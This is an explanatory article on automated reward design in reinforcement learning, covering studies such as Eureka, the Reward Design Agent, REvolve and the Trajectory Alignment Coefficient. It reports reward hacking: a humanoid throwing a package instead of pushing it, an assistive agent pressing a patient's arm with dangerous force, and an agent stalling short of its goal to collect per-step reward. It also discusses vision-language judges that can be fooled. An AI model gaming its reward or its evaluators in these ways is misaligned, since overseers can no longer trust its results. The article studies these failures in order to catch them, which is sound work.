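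Side effects can be much worse than a knocked-over object. One agent in that benchmark, trained to scratch a patient's itch, earned at least 75% of what the researchers treated as full marks on the task's expert-written reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. That reward included a term for contact force, so a reward can measure the right quantity and still penalize it too little.

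### Separating the reward from the learner

A success rate depends on both the reward and the algorithm that learned from it. Even the faulty cup code could score 100% on a test that checked for spills if the learner were too weak to discover the fast run that spills. A stronger learner would discover that run and fail the test.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues measured how much the ranking of reward functions depends on the learner. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid, where the true score is the time an agent spends not hungry. A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. After excluding functions that obviously favour the wrong behaviour, they had 5,196 left.

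They trained ten agents on each function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger over all of training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs of functions that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

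Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, which means the two rankings agreed on about 53.5% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Changing the learning rate gave a tau of 0.11. Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 of the functions, and tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward function, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger, while those trained with A2C spent 107.

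These numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat. The score adds up performance over all of training, so it reflects how fast an agent learns as well as how good it becomes, and chance differences between agents push tau toward zero. But the most extreme reversals held up when the researchers repeated the experiments with many more agents, up to 1,000 per setting.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train the best agent they could in the same world. Participants could choose any reward, algorithm and settings, and the ten best received a cash bonus. They tried about four rewards each. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and settled on one that was correct in at least the easiest layouts. Of those 22, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's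 rejected reward scored 138,092 with DDQN, while the reward they submitted scored 1,031.

More worryingly, 16 of the 30 experts submitted a reward that was wrong for the task in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners. An expert who got an easy layout could see an agent succeed and have no reason to suspect the reward. The study covers only one small world where everybody knew the true objective, so both problems could well be worse elsewhere.

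Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as the true problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Eureka's split between F and the generated code follows this pattern, but it doesn't determine which learner to use for the evaluation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* deliberately uses a modest learner for Meta-World, because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. With the stronger learner, a success rate near 100% on those tasks would show that they are easy but would reveal very little about the reward.

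### Short runs and long runs

Training takes a lot of compute, so automated searches often judge candidate rewards after a short training run. This assumes that the reward that looks best early will still look best later.

In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on a simulated arm that has to open a cabinet. They paused training at several points and copied the learner's whole state, so that every candidate reward started from the same agent. They trained each copy a little longer on one of three hand-designed rewards, here called X, Y and Z, then scored all the copies with the same success measure. The table shows which reward won most often, and in what share of repeated comparisons.

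| Updates before the copy | After 50 more updates | After 100 more | After 200 more | After 400 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | X, 75% | X, 50% | X, 50% | X, 50% |
| 1,000 | Y, 100% | Z, 50% | Z, 100% | Z, 100% |
| 1,500 | Y, 75% | Y, 100% | Z, 50% | Z, 100% |
| 2,000 | Y, 50% | Y, 50% | Z, 50% | Z, 100% |

In the row for 1,500 updates, Y won every comparison made after 100 further updates, but Z won every comparison made after 400. Repeating the shorter test would only have made the researchers more confident in Y. The wins for X in the first row mean little, because the agent could barely do the task and the margins were tiny.

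If different rewards suit different stages, switching between them may help. Over eight training runs each, agents trained from the start on the reward closest to the task had an average peak score of 0.215. Agents that first had a short warm-up on an easier reward reached 0.389, but doubling the warm-up cut this to 0.233. The results varied so much from run to run that the gain in peak score could be due to chance (p = 0.305). Extra training also narrowed the gap by bringing agents without a warm-up to 0.339.

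Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with rewards written by language models. The warm-up raised the average peak from 0.145 to 0.207 in one set of candidates and from 0.211 to 0.639 in another. A search that keeps only the best reward from a short trial could therefore discard the one that would have worked best later, or keep one that is useful only as a warm-up.

Two of their other tasks could not separate the methods. In a ball-balancing task, every method reached the maximum score of 499, and in a block-stacking task, every method failed. So success rates can rank rewards only on tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the learner being used.

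### Choosing a reward by its score

A search that tries many rewards and keeps the one with the highest score selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose 16 rewards are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%, and chance in training shifts each measured rate by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 16 will score about 68% on average, and the best of 400 such rewards will score about 80%. A new agent trained on either winner would still have an expected success rate of 50%.

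Real training can be less predictable than this. In Wu and colleagues' experiment without a warm-up, the same reward gave peak scores from 0.000 to 0.689 across the eight runs. Eureka trains only one agent per candidate during its search, so a worse program can easily outscore a better one by chance. Ma and colleagues train five new agents on the final program, so luck in the search runs doesn't carry over into the reported score.

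Reporting the best of ten checkpoints reintroduces some luck. The best checkpoint can score much higher than the last one. Wu and colleagues' agents with the short warm-up peaked at 0.389 on average but finished at 0.163, and those without it fell from 0.215 to 0.022. Taking the best checkpoint can also favor methods whose success rates fluctuate more, even when every method gets the same number of checkpoints, as in Ma and colleagues' comparison. An agent that stays at 50% success throughout scores 50%, while one that swings between 30% and 70% scores 70%. Ma and colleagues observe that learning was less smooth with their generated rewards than with the human-written ones, so taking the best checkpoint may have helped the generated rewards more.

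One way around this is to choose the checkpoint with the highest return under the generated reward and only then measure its success rate, so that the test doesn't influence the choice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried 30 changes to existing search methods, and this change was one of only four that clearly improved results.

Fresh training runs can't correct for flaws in the test. If hurrying and spilling is easier to learn than carrying a cup carefully, a search guided by the simple cup test will tend to keep code with no spill penalty. Five new agents trained on that code will all pass despite spilling, so the success rate will be high and stable.

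One of the rewards in *Text2Reward* may be a milder case. The expert's reward for opening a door ended with a stage for steadying the door. The generated code left that stage out, which made the task easier to learn, and it outperformed the expert's reward. According to the researchers, the agents finished the task "in a slightly different manner".

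## What does watching the trained agent reveal?

A person watching the trained agent can notice problems that a completion test misses because its author didn't anticipate them, such as coffee on the floor, or the robot in *Text2Reward* that lay down in the wrong orientation.

Watching takes time, though. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that researchers typically compare robot policies on 20 to 30 real-world trials, which is too few to distinguish them with statistical confidence. Several recent systems therefore use a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text, to identify what the agent did in a recording.

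### How the Reward Design Agent works

The Reward Design Agent, which Lee and colleagues developed at Meta and published in June 2026, runs a search much like Eureka's. The main difference is that GPT-5 looks at recordings of the trained policies and uses them to choose and revise rewards.

The search starts with the instruction, the environment's code and a picture of the scene. GPT-5 splits the task into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a complex one. It then writes four candidate rewards for a tabletop task or eight for a humanoid task. Each candidate is a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks, plus a large bonus for success.

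The system trains a separate policy for each candidate and records three runs of it on video. GPT-5 receives 20 images per query, along with the values of the reward terms. For each subtask, it describes what the agent did, gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score. A candidate's score is the average across subtasks and runs, and the candidate with the highest average wins the round.

GPT-5 then looks for failures that recur across the winner's runs. It can reword one subtask to make a requirement more explicit, and it writes new candidates by changing the winning code to fix the failure. After five rounds, the search returns the best reward it found. This takes 20 to 40 GPU hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one.

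Unlike Eureka, this search doesn't use the benchmark's success rate to choose the best rewards. It still depends on a human-written success test, because GPT-5 reads the test in the environment's code and writes rewards that give the bonus when the agent passes it.

### The package task

In one task, a simulated humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a goal. The humanoid trained on Eureka's reward threw the package instead. The benchmark counts a run as successful if the package ends up within 0.1 metres of the goal, however it got there. Throwing is a practical shortcut because the package, though 0.8 metres wide, weighs only about 2.6 kilograms according to the environment's code.

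An early policy from the Reward Design Agent leaned its torso against the package and pushed. GPT-5 had split the task into seven subtasks, the third of which was to place both hands firmly on the rear of the package. It gave this subtask 0.5, because the hands made only weak and uneven contact, and concluded that the rewards for moving the package outweighed the reward for using the hands. It then reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both palms and changed the code. In simplified form, the new rule was:

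```python
both_hands = min(left_hand, right_hand)
r_push     = push_speed * both_hands
r_progress = progress * both_hands
```

The first version of the code that Lee and colleagues published averages the two hand scores, so a high score for the left hand can offset a low score for the right. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the minimum is 0.1. The first version also rewards progress toward the goal whether or not the hands are in place. Under the new rule, the agent gets very little reward for moving the package unless both hands are in place.

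The success rate on this task had already reached 1.0 when the alignment score, a rating of how well the behaviour follows the instruction, was 0.30. Further rounds raised alignment to 0.68. A search guided by success alone would have had nothing left to improve, and Eureka's alignment score on the task was 0.28.

The revised code still doesn't measure contact. It scores each hand by its distance from the centre of the package's rear face and adjusts for whether the hand is behind the package. A hand hovering 5 centimetres behind the centre scores about 0.77, while a hand pressed flat against the face 20 centimetres to one side scores about 0.36. GPT-5 interpreted the requirement correctly, but the interface it was given listed hand positions and no contact forces.

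The first version has another problem that is missing from GPT-5's revision notes. Success gives 8 points once and ends the run, while the other terms can add up to 1.1 points at every step. With the discount factor of 0.98 used for humanoid tasks, delaying success by one step lowers its value by 0.16 points. But the agent receives about a quarter of a point for each step that the package stands still just outside the target area, not counting any reward for the robot's posture. The agent therefore gets more reward by stopping just short of the goal.

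The run that GPT-5 analysed ended this way, with the package almost at the goal and the robot pressed against it. GPT-5 noticed that the run never registered as a success, but its revision concerned only the hands. The analysis and the published code use different names for the reward terms, so the analysis may describe another candidate. Later rewards evidently avoided the problem, since success reached 1.0. Still, a few lines of arithmetic on the code would have explained the failure, which the images showed but could not explain.

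Recordings can also help when an agent fails to learn a task at all. In the PlugCharger task, the robot picked up a charger, carried it to the socket and hovered there. GPT-5 found that the reward levelled off near the socket, so pushing further earned little extra reward. The revised code included a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre. The full system succeeded in 67% of runs on this task, while Eureka succeeded in none.

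### Alignment and success scores

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four tasks from HumanoidBench. They measured success with the benchmarks' own tests. To measure alignment, they gave five videos of each trained policy to GPT-4.1, which rated from 1 to 5 how well each video followed the instruction. They then converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale.

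| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written, with intermediate rewards | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 or 0.25 | 0.05 or 0.08 |
| Success test only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 for the human-written rewards on HumanoidBench, but its chart gives 0.16 and 0.05. The chart's figures match the averages of the individual task results.

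The two automated methods were close on the tabletop tasks. On the humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent scored much higher on alignment but Eureka had the higher success rate, so which method looks better depends on the measure. The project page, *RDA* (2026), describes the Reward Design Agent as the only method to solve package delivery. Eureka's policies passed the benchmark's test for that task in 95% of runs, so the claim holds only if solving the task includes doing it the right way.

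Lee and colleagues added the system's components to Eureka one at a time to find out which part mattered. They averaged the results over PlugCharger and the package task, with three random seeds.

| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| With training continued from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| With analysis of recorded runs as well | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| With subtasks as well (the full system) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

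Analysing the recorded runs accounts for almost all of the improvement in alignment. However, GPT-5 receives the reward code and the values of the reward terms during the run as well as the images. Its instructions are to describe the behaviour from the images and then classify success using the reward values. Eureka gets only the mean, minimum and maximum of each term. Some of the gain could therefore come from the more detailed numbers, and no version of the experiment used those numbers without the images.

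Using reward values as evidence also makes the judgment partly circular. If a term for hand contact reads the wrong variable, it can give GPT-5 a value indicating that the hands are in place when they are not.

The benefit of subtasks is less certain than it appears from the table. The table gives an average success rate of 1.00 with subtasks, but the paper's results for individual tasks are 1.00 on the package task and 0.67 on PlugCharger. These average about 0.83, the same as without subtasks.

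### Can the alignment score be trusted?

The Reward Design Agent's search on a humanoid task trains up to 40 policies and keeps the ones that GPT-5 scores highest. GPT-4.1 then gives the final ratings. Lee and colleagues chose a different model to reduce bias, but OpenAI made both, and they may have some of the same blind spots. Eureka doesn't select for visual approval, so any shared blind spot would favour the Reward Design Agent.

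Some evidence suggests that related models make similar mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues compared the errors of 13 models that judge robot recordings. In the average pair, both models got 28% of the recordings wrong that at least one of them got wrong. The figure was 40% for the 8-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. The researchers didn't test GPT-5 or GPT-4.1, so the overlap between those two is unknown.

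The paper's appendix reports no comparison between GPT-4.1's ratings and human ratings. GPT-4.1 rated every video four times, which reduces random variation but not any error it makes every time. A small validation study would be enough, in which people could rate a hundred of the videos without knowing which method produced them.

GPT-4.1, the judge, appears to have made a serious error on HumanoidBench's basketball task. It gave the Reward Design Agent's policies an alignment score of 1.00, although their success rate was 0.00. The rating instructions reserve the top score for runs in which the agent achieves every goal as intended. Lee and colleagues also report that rewards for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it at the basket, which suggests that the benchmark's test was right.

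Excluding the basketball task lowers the Reward Design Agent's average alignment on HumanoidBench from 0.70 to 0.60 and Eureka's from 0.47 to 0.46, which shrinks the agent's lead from 0.23 to 0.14. Eureka scored higher on the door-opening task, 0.29 to 0.17, though neither method ever succeeded at it.

Some of the reported alignment scores are also too low for the paper's own scale. The paper defines the score as the average rating divided by 5, and the lowest rating is 1, so no score should be below 0.2. But it reports 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task, and several scores of zero elsewhere.

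The researchers probably used a different conversion from the one they describe. All 64 scores for individual tasks match multiples of 1/24 rounded to two decimal places. Averaging 60 ratings and dividing by 5, as the paper describes, would give multiples of 1/300, and it is very unlikely that all 64 scores would then land on these values. Averaging six ratings rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1 would give multiples of 1/24, and so would averaging 24 yes-or-no judgments.

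A different conversion wouldn't necessarily change the ranking of the methods, but it would affect what the scores mean. The package policy's 0.68 corresponds to an average rating of 3.4 if the ratings were divided by 5, or about 3.7 if they were rescaled so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 1. Both are below 4, the rating for a run that is mostly correct with minor mistakes. So judging by GPT-4.1's ratings, even the improved policy didn't follow the instruction very closely.

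Despite these problems, GPT-5's visual feedback probably helped the search find better rewards. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of candidates per round from one to eight, alignment rose from 0.46 to 0.84 and success rose from 0.20 to 1.00. The success test doesn't depend on either model's judgments of the videos. Without human ratings, it is harder to say how much the behaviour improved.

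### How accurately models judge robot videos

*OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a system that generates robot videos, compares GPT-5's judgments with human labels on 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 78. It accepted only 10% of the failures but rejected about a third of the successes.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, asked 22 models to rate progress from 1 to 5 in 2,831 robot recordings with human-verified scores. GPT-5's ratings were off by 0.81 points on average, but by only 0.28 on one collection of recordings and 1.37 on another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error would be about 0.2, close to the Reward Design Agent's lead over Eureka on the humanoid tasks. Averaging many ratings can cancel random errors, but not a tendency to overrate a particular kind of behaviour.

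*FailBench* covers a wider range of recordings, with 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Navasardyan and colleagues scored 13 models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, and GPT-4o reached 0.69.

Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, and badly when it depended on physical contact. No model exceeded 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. This is worrying for the package task, where the whole dispute was about contact between the hands and the box. But *FailBench* includes no humanoids, and it doesn't cover the newest models, which may do better.

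Navasardyan and colleagues also found that the model whose reasoning they examined tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake more often on the *OSCAR* clips. No standard correction exists for a lenient or strict judge, so anyone using a model as a judge needs to check it on recordings of their own task.

Specialised training can produce a much more accurate judge for a particular setup. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on 52,598 records of robot attempts and reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts, all by the same model of robot. The judge takes about a quarter of a second per attempt, so it could score every run in a large experiment.

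That accuracy may not carry over to other robots. *Guardian* (2025), another specialised model, recognised 91% of successes and 76% of failures on its own test sets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was about 84% there and 63% on *FailBench*. On its own tests, it caught 96% of the failures in which the robot made no progress, but only 61% of those in which the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong position or state.

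Errors matter more when an agent trains on the judgments. In two experiments with a real robot arm, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues compared rewards from a person, from their own specialised model and from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The starting policy moved a toy monkey successfully in 5% of trials. After training, it succeeded in 75% with the human rewards, 50% with the specialised model's and 10% with Gemini's. For opening a drawer, the rates after training were 90%, 80% and 45%, in the same order. The specialised model's average error on the benchmark was 0.67 points and Gemini's was 0.91, so a modest difference in accuracy accompanied a large difference in success, though each success rate comes from only 20 trials.

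### Ways to improve the judgments

One easy improvement is to show the model a closer view. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash find the part of the image that would show the outcome, then judge a version cropped to that area. This corrected 223 judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong, and raised balanced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

Another approach is to separate describing from judging. In *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026), the model observes 32 frames before it sees the task instruction, which should make the instruction less likely to bias its observations. Its designers also revised the system using 100 ordinary videos and 80 that included attempts to fool it. Such videos are a good test for a judge that will guide a search, because the search may find the same tricks.

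A system can also combine video with measurements from the simulator. Krafton AI's *Prompt-to-Policy* (2026) takes a request such as "do a backflip", writes a reward and trains several policies. A program and a vision-language model then assess the results in parallel, and another component combines their assessments. If the policy fails, a language model diagnoses the problem, rewrites the reward and adjusts the training settings.

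Each judge can catch failures that the other misses. A program can measure to the millimetre where a package ended up, and a vision-language model can detect that the robot threw it. But *Prompt-to-Policy* also generates the judging program from the user's request, so a requirement that the user left out may be missing from the reward and from both judgments. Its documentation gives no figures for how often either judge agrees with people.

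### What a video doesn't show

Force is often invisible on camera, so the assistive robot that pressed dangerously hard on a patient's arm might have looked much like one touching it gently. Four of the sources in *FailBench* recorded force or sound, but none of the models used those recordings. In a simulator, reading the force directly is usually better than asking a model to infer it from pictures.

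A fast event, such as a brief kick, could happen entirely between two frames. A humanoid run in Lee and colleagues' experiments lasts up to 500 steps. If the images are evenly spaced, the 20 images given to GPT-5 show one step in every 25, and the 50 given to GPT-4.1 show one in every ten.

A small number of videos will also miss most rare failures, however accurate the judge is. Suppose a policy spills the cup in 5% of runs. The search uses three videos for each candidate, and there is an 86% chance that none of them will show a spill. With five videos, the chance is still 77%. It takes 59 videos to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one spill.

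Finally, a video of one policy can't show how the reward would treat behaviour that the agent never tried. An agent that walks too slowly to spill anything looks the same on video whether or not its reward penalises spills.

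## What do human preference checks measure?

Researchers can also ask people to judge behaviour directly, instead of using a model that rates videos in their place. They can train policies on different rewards, show people the resulting behaviour and ask which they prefer. They can also have a person rank a set of trajectories and test whether the reward code puts them in the same order.

Comparing policies tests everything that shaped the behaviour, including the learning algorithm and luck in training. Ranking trajectories tests only the reward code, and it needs no further training once someone has recorded the runs. The two checks can have different results. For example, viewers might like a slow, careful agent even though it was trained on the faulty cup code.

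### Twenty viewers and two running robots

Ma and colleagues ran a small study of the first kind with Eureka. The instruction was to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible, and the fitness function measured only forward progress. Besides the usual search, they tried a version in which the language model wrote one reward per round, and a researcher watched the robot and typed comments for the model before the next. The first robot did a kind of forward squat jump, the second a duck walk with its torso low, and the third hopped on one foot. Each time, the researcher asked for something closer to normal running.

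Twenty students who had no part in the research then watched two videos in random order, one of the robot trained with these comments and one of the robot from the original search. Fifteen preferred the robot trained with comments, although it was about 26% slower (a forward velocity of 5.58 against 7.53) and would have scored lower on the fitness function.

If the viewers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer the slower robot runs from 51% to 91%. That interval accounts for variation between viewers but not between training runs, since everyone judged the same two videos.

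The vote is also weak evidence about the code. From the second round to the fourth, the generated reward included a term labelled a penalty for having both feet off the ground. According to the environment's code, the two numbers it uses are forces on joints, and the foot sensors are elsewhere in the list. The term also adds up its count over all the simulated robots and gives each the same penalty, so a robot that jumps is penalized no more than one that doesn't. The viewers could like the gait even if this term did nothing to produce it.

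The researcher's comments were meant to require no expertise, but in the fourth, the researcher pointed out that the new code had dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, which someone who only watched the videos couldn't have known.

### Ratings from many comparisons

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) makes human comparisons part of the search. In each of seven rounds, GPT-4 writes 16 rewards, and each one trains a policy. Ten people then each compare 20 pairs of video clips, which last 30 to 40 seconds, and can declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work. GPT-4 reads this feedback when it changes a successful reward or combines two of them.

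A program converts the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings a and b, A's expected score against B is 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)). After each comparison, the program adds 32 × (actual score − expected score) to A's rating, where the actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Beating an equally rated policy therefore raises a policy's rating by 16 points.

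For the final evaluation, a new group of people compared the best policy from each method. Hazra and colleagues also gave one version of Eureka the same kind of human feedback, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the search method.

| Source of the behaviour | Driving | Humanoid running | Robot hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
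| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback raised the rating in all six comparisons with automatic feedback. The gaps ranged from 46 to 123 points, or expected scores of about 57% to 67%. This advantage is moderate, but clearer than REvolve's lead over Eureka when both had human feedback. On the humanoid, that lead was 29 points, or an expected score of 54%.

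The ratings have no error bars, and Hazra and colleagues ran each search with only two random seeds. REvolve and the human driver are 11 points apart, which is less than a single win is worth, so the comparison can't show which of them people prefer.

Elo ratings are also relative, and these came from short clips. When the researchers trained new driving agents on REvolve's best reward in a simulated area with heavier traffic, the agents lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps, while the human driver lasted all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the agents' vision sometimes missed oncoming cars, which would not be a flaw in the reward. Either way, a rating close to a human's did not mean the reward would produce human-level driving elsewhere.

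This kind of check takes a lot of time and compute because people can't compare policies until the policies are trained. For driving, each round of training took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues designed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) to compare a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by return, without training on the reward.

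The calculation goes through the trajectories in pairs. Let P be the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the coefficient is Kendall's tau, which Booth and colleagues also used: (P − Q) / (P + Q). Now let X be the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y the number that only the person ties. The full formula is:

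TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

The first bracket counts the pairs where the person has a preference, and the second counts the pairs where the reward gives different returns. Dividing by the geometric mean of these counts lowers the score of a reward that avoids mistakes by giving pairs equal returns. The score leaves out pairs that are tied for both the person and the reward.

Suppose the designer of the cup task ranks the four runs from best to worst: A (clean delivery), B (delivery with a spill), C (standing still) and D (dropping the cup). The original code gives them returns of 6, 8, −5 and −1, respectively. A spill penalty of 5, which also applies to the dropped cup, changes the returns to 6, 3, −5 and −6.

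| Pair | Designer prefers | Original code prefers | Code with spill penalty prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A |
| A and C | A | A | A |
| A and D | A | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | B |
| B and D | B | B | B |
| C and D | C | D | C |

The original code agrees on four pairs and disagrees on two, so it scores (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. The code with the penalty agrees on all six and scores 1.

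Any spill penalty between 4 and 13 points would also score 1, because the coefficient doesn't measure the size of the differences. A penalty of 12.5 would still score 1, but the spilled delivery would get −4.5, only half a point more than standing still, so a clumsy agent would gain very little by trying to carry the cup.

A single score also doesn't show which pairs are wrong. A reward with a penalty of 3 scores 0.67 because the code ranks dropping the cup above standing still. A penalty of 20 also scores 0.67, but because the code ranks standing still above a spilled delivery. A designer has to look at the pairs to know that the first penalty should be raised and the second lowered.

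The sparse cup reward gives 1 for a full cup and 0 for everything else. It matches the human preference on the three pairs that include A and ties the other three, so its score is 3 / √(6 × 3) = 0.71. That is more than twice the original code's score, although the sparse reward may be much harder to learn from.

A useful measure should give the same score to rewards that differ only in form. Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to every step, leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged if the runs a person compares start from the same distribution of states. However, these proofs assume runs that never end. In the cup task, where runs have different lengths, adding half a point per second cancels the time penalty. The two deliveries then tie at 10 and the two failures tie at 0, which raises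 the coefficient from 0.33 to 0.82. The score should change in this case because the extra points change what the agent should do.

People can also rank gambles. In the earlier driving example, a car that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 4, compared with 0 for staying parked. If a person would rather stay parked, the reward orders one of the six pairs wrongly and scores 0.67. The same reward scores perfectly if the person ranks only a safe trip, a parked car and a crash.

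### Does the coefficient help people design rewards?

There are two small studies of practitioners. In the food-and-water study from 2025, Muslimani and colleagues told 11 practitioners that they were working with a domain expert and showed them the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. The practitioners then chose one reward function from a pair, four times under each of three conditions.

When participants saw only the functions, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% with a chart of the two rankings added. The paper's figure of 41% better selection is thus a relative increase, and the difference is 28 percentage points. Nine of the 11 participants (82%) preferred having the coefficient. Participants also rated the work as less demanding with it, though three of them made perfect choices without any help.

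The expert was fictional, and the researchers ranked the 12 trajectories by the task's own score. They used the same score to decide which reward function was better, so the participants had a ranking that was correct by construction, which a real expert might not provide. The choices were also fairly clear-cut. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward trained agents that averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger, while agents trained with the better reward averaged between 30 and 52.

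Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave participants the harder task of choosing eight weights in a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and picked the better run in 148 pairs of video clips, and participants watched 15 of those pairs. After every change to the weights, they saw the recalculated returns of both runs in each pair. Six of the 11 participants also saw the coefficient.

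Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. The one-sided p-value was 0.042, so a two-sided test would probably have missed the usual 0.05 threshold. The group without the coefficient had five people, and its standard error could be that large only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. If a second person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

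Still, the result is encouraging because both groups could already check each pair themselves. The coefficient only summarised that information, which may be why it reduced participants' workload. Even with the coefficient, the job wasn't quick. Participants who had it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

Neither study tested code written by a language model. In the first, people chose between rewards that came mostly from earlier human participants, and in the second, people tuned the weights of existing terms. Muslimani and colleagues explicitly assume that the eight terms in Lunar Lander are enough to express the goal. The studies therefore show that the coefficient may help people choose and adjust rewards, but they don't show how well it would reveal a missing term in generated code.

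They also don't show that a high score guarantees success. In the 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues had a program learn the weights from the 148 pairs by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. This version replaces each pair's +1 or −1 with a curve, tanh(α × difference in return), so the program can improve the weights gradually. The resulting rewards led to landings on the pad in 70% of runs, compared with 100% for the simulation's default reward.

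### When raters disagree

People can want different things from the same task. The 2026 paper has an example from Gran Turismo 7, a racing game. The program learned very different rewards from one set of preferences for aggressive driving and another for timid driving. The aggressive reward had a weight of 2.7 on overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions, while the timid reward had no weight on overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4.

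If two people rank a set of runs in exactly opposite orders, a reward that scores 1 against one person's ranking scores −1 against the other's. Pooling their choices would give every reward that doesn't tie any runs a score of 0, which could look like a fault in the reward code.

Elo ratings also don't distinguish disagreement among viewers from uncertainty within each viewer. Suppose 60% of viewers always prefer careful driving and 40% always prefer fast driving. The careful policy will end up about 70 points ahead, the same lead it would have if every viewer were unsure and chose it 60% of the time. REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka in driving could come from either situation, or from a mixture.

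Group preferences can be circular, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward can match all three preferences, because returns always form a consistent order, so the best possible score on those pairs is 0.33. Muslimani and colleagues assume that the person's preferences are not circular. Experiments that replace people with a task score also avoid the problem, but this is a weakness if the aim is to learn about people. *Scientists Use Human Preferences to Train AI Agents 30x Faster*, which describes one system tested this way, acknowledges that these substitutes may miss circular preferences and cases where people can't rank the samples at all.

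A simple remedy is to compute a separate score for each person. On two other simulated tasks, the 2026 paper trained a separate reward model for each of six or seven annotators and averaged the results only afterwards. It leaves the harder question of combining several experts' preferences to future work. For a designer checking one piece of code, the individual scores may be enough, since they show whether a low average reflects a bad reward or disagreement about the task.

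### How many runs do people need to see?

Nobody can rank every possible trajectory, so the score depends on the sample. Muslimani and colleagues measured how much by scoring 54 reward functions on 1,200 trajectories from the food-and-water world and then on smaller random sets. The average Kendall's tau between the small-set and full-set scores was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100.

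So a dozen runs can give a reasonable idea of which rewards are better, at least in a 4×4 grid. A larger task will probably need more. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a vision-language model supplied the preferences, and the coefficient became a reliable filter only above a certain number of preferences.

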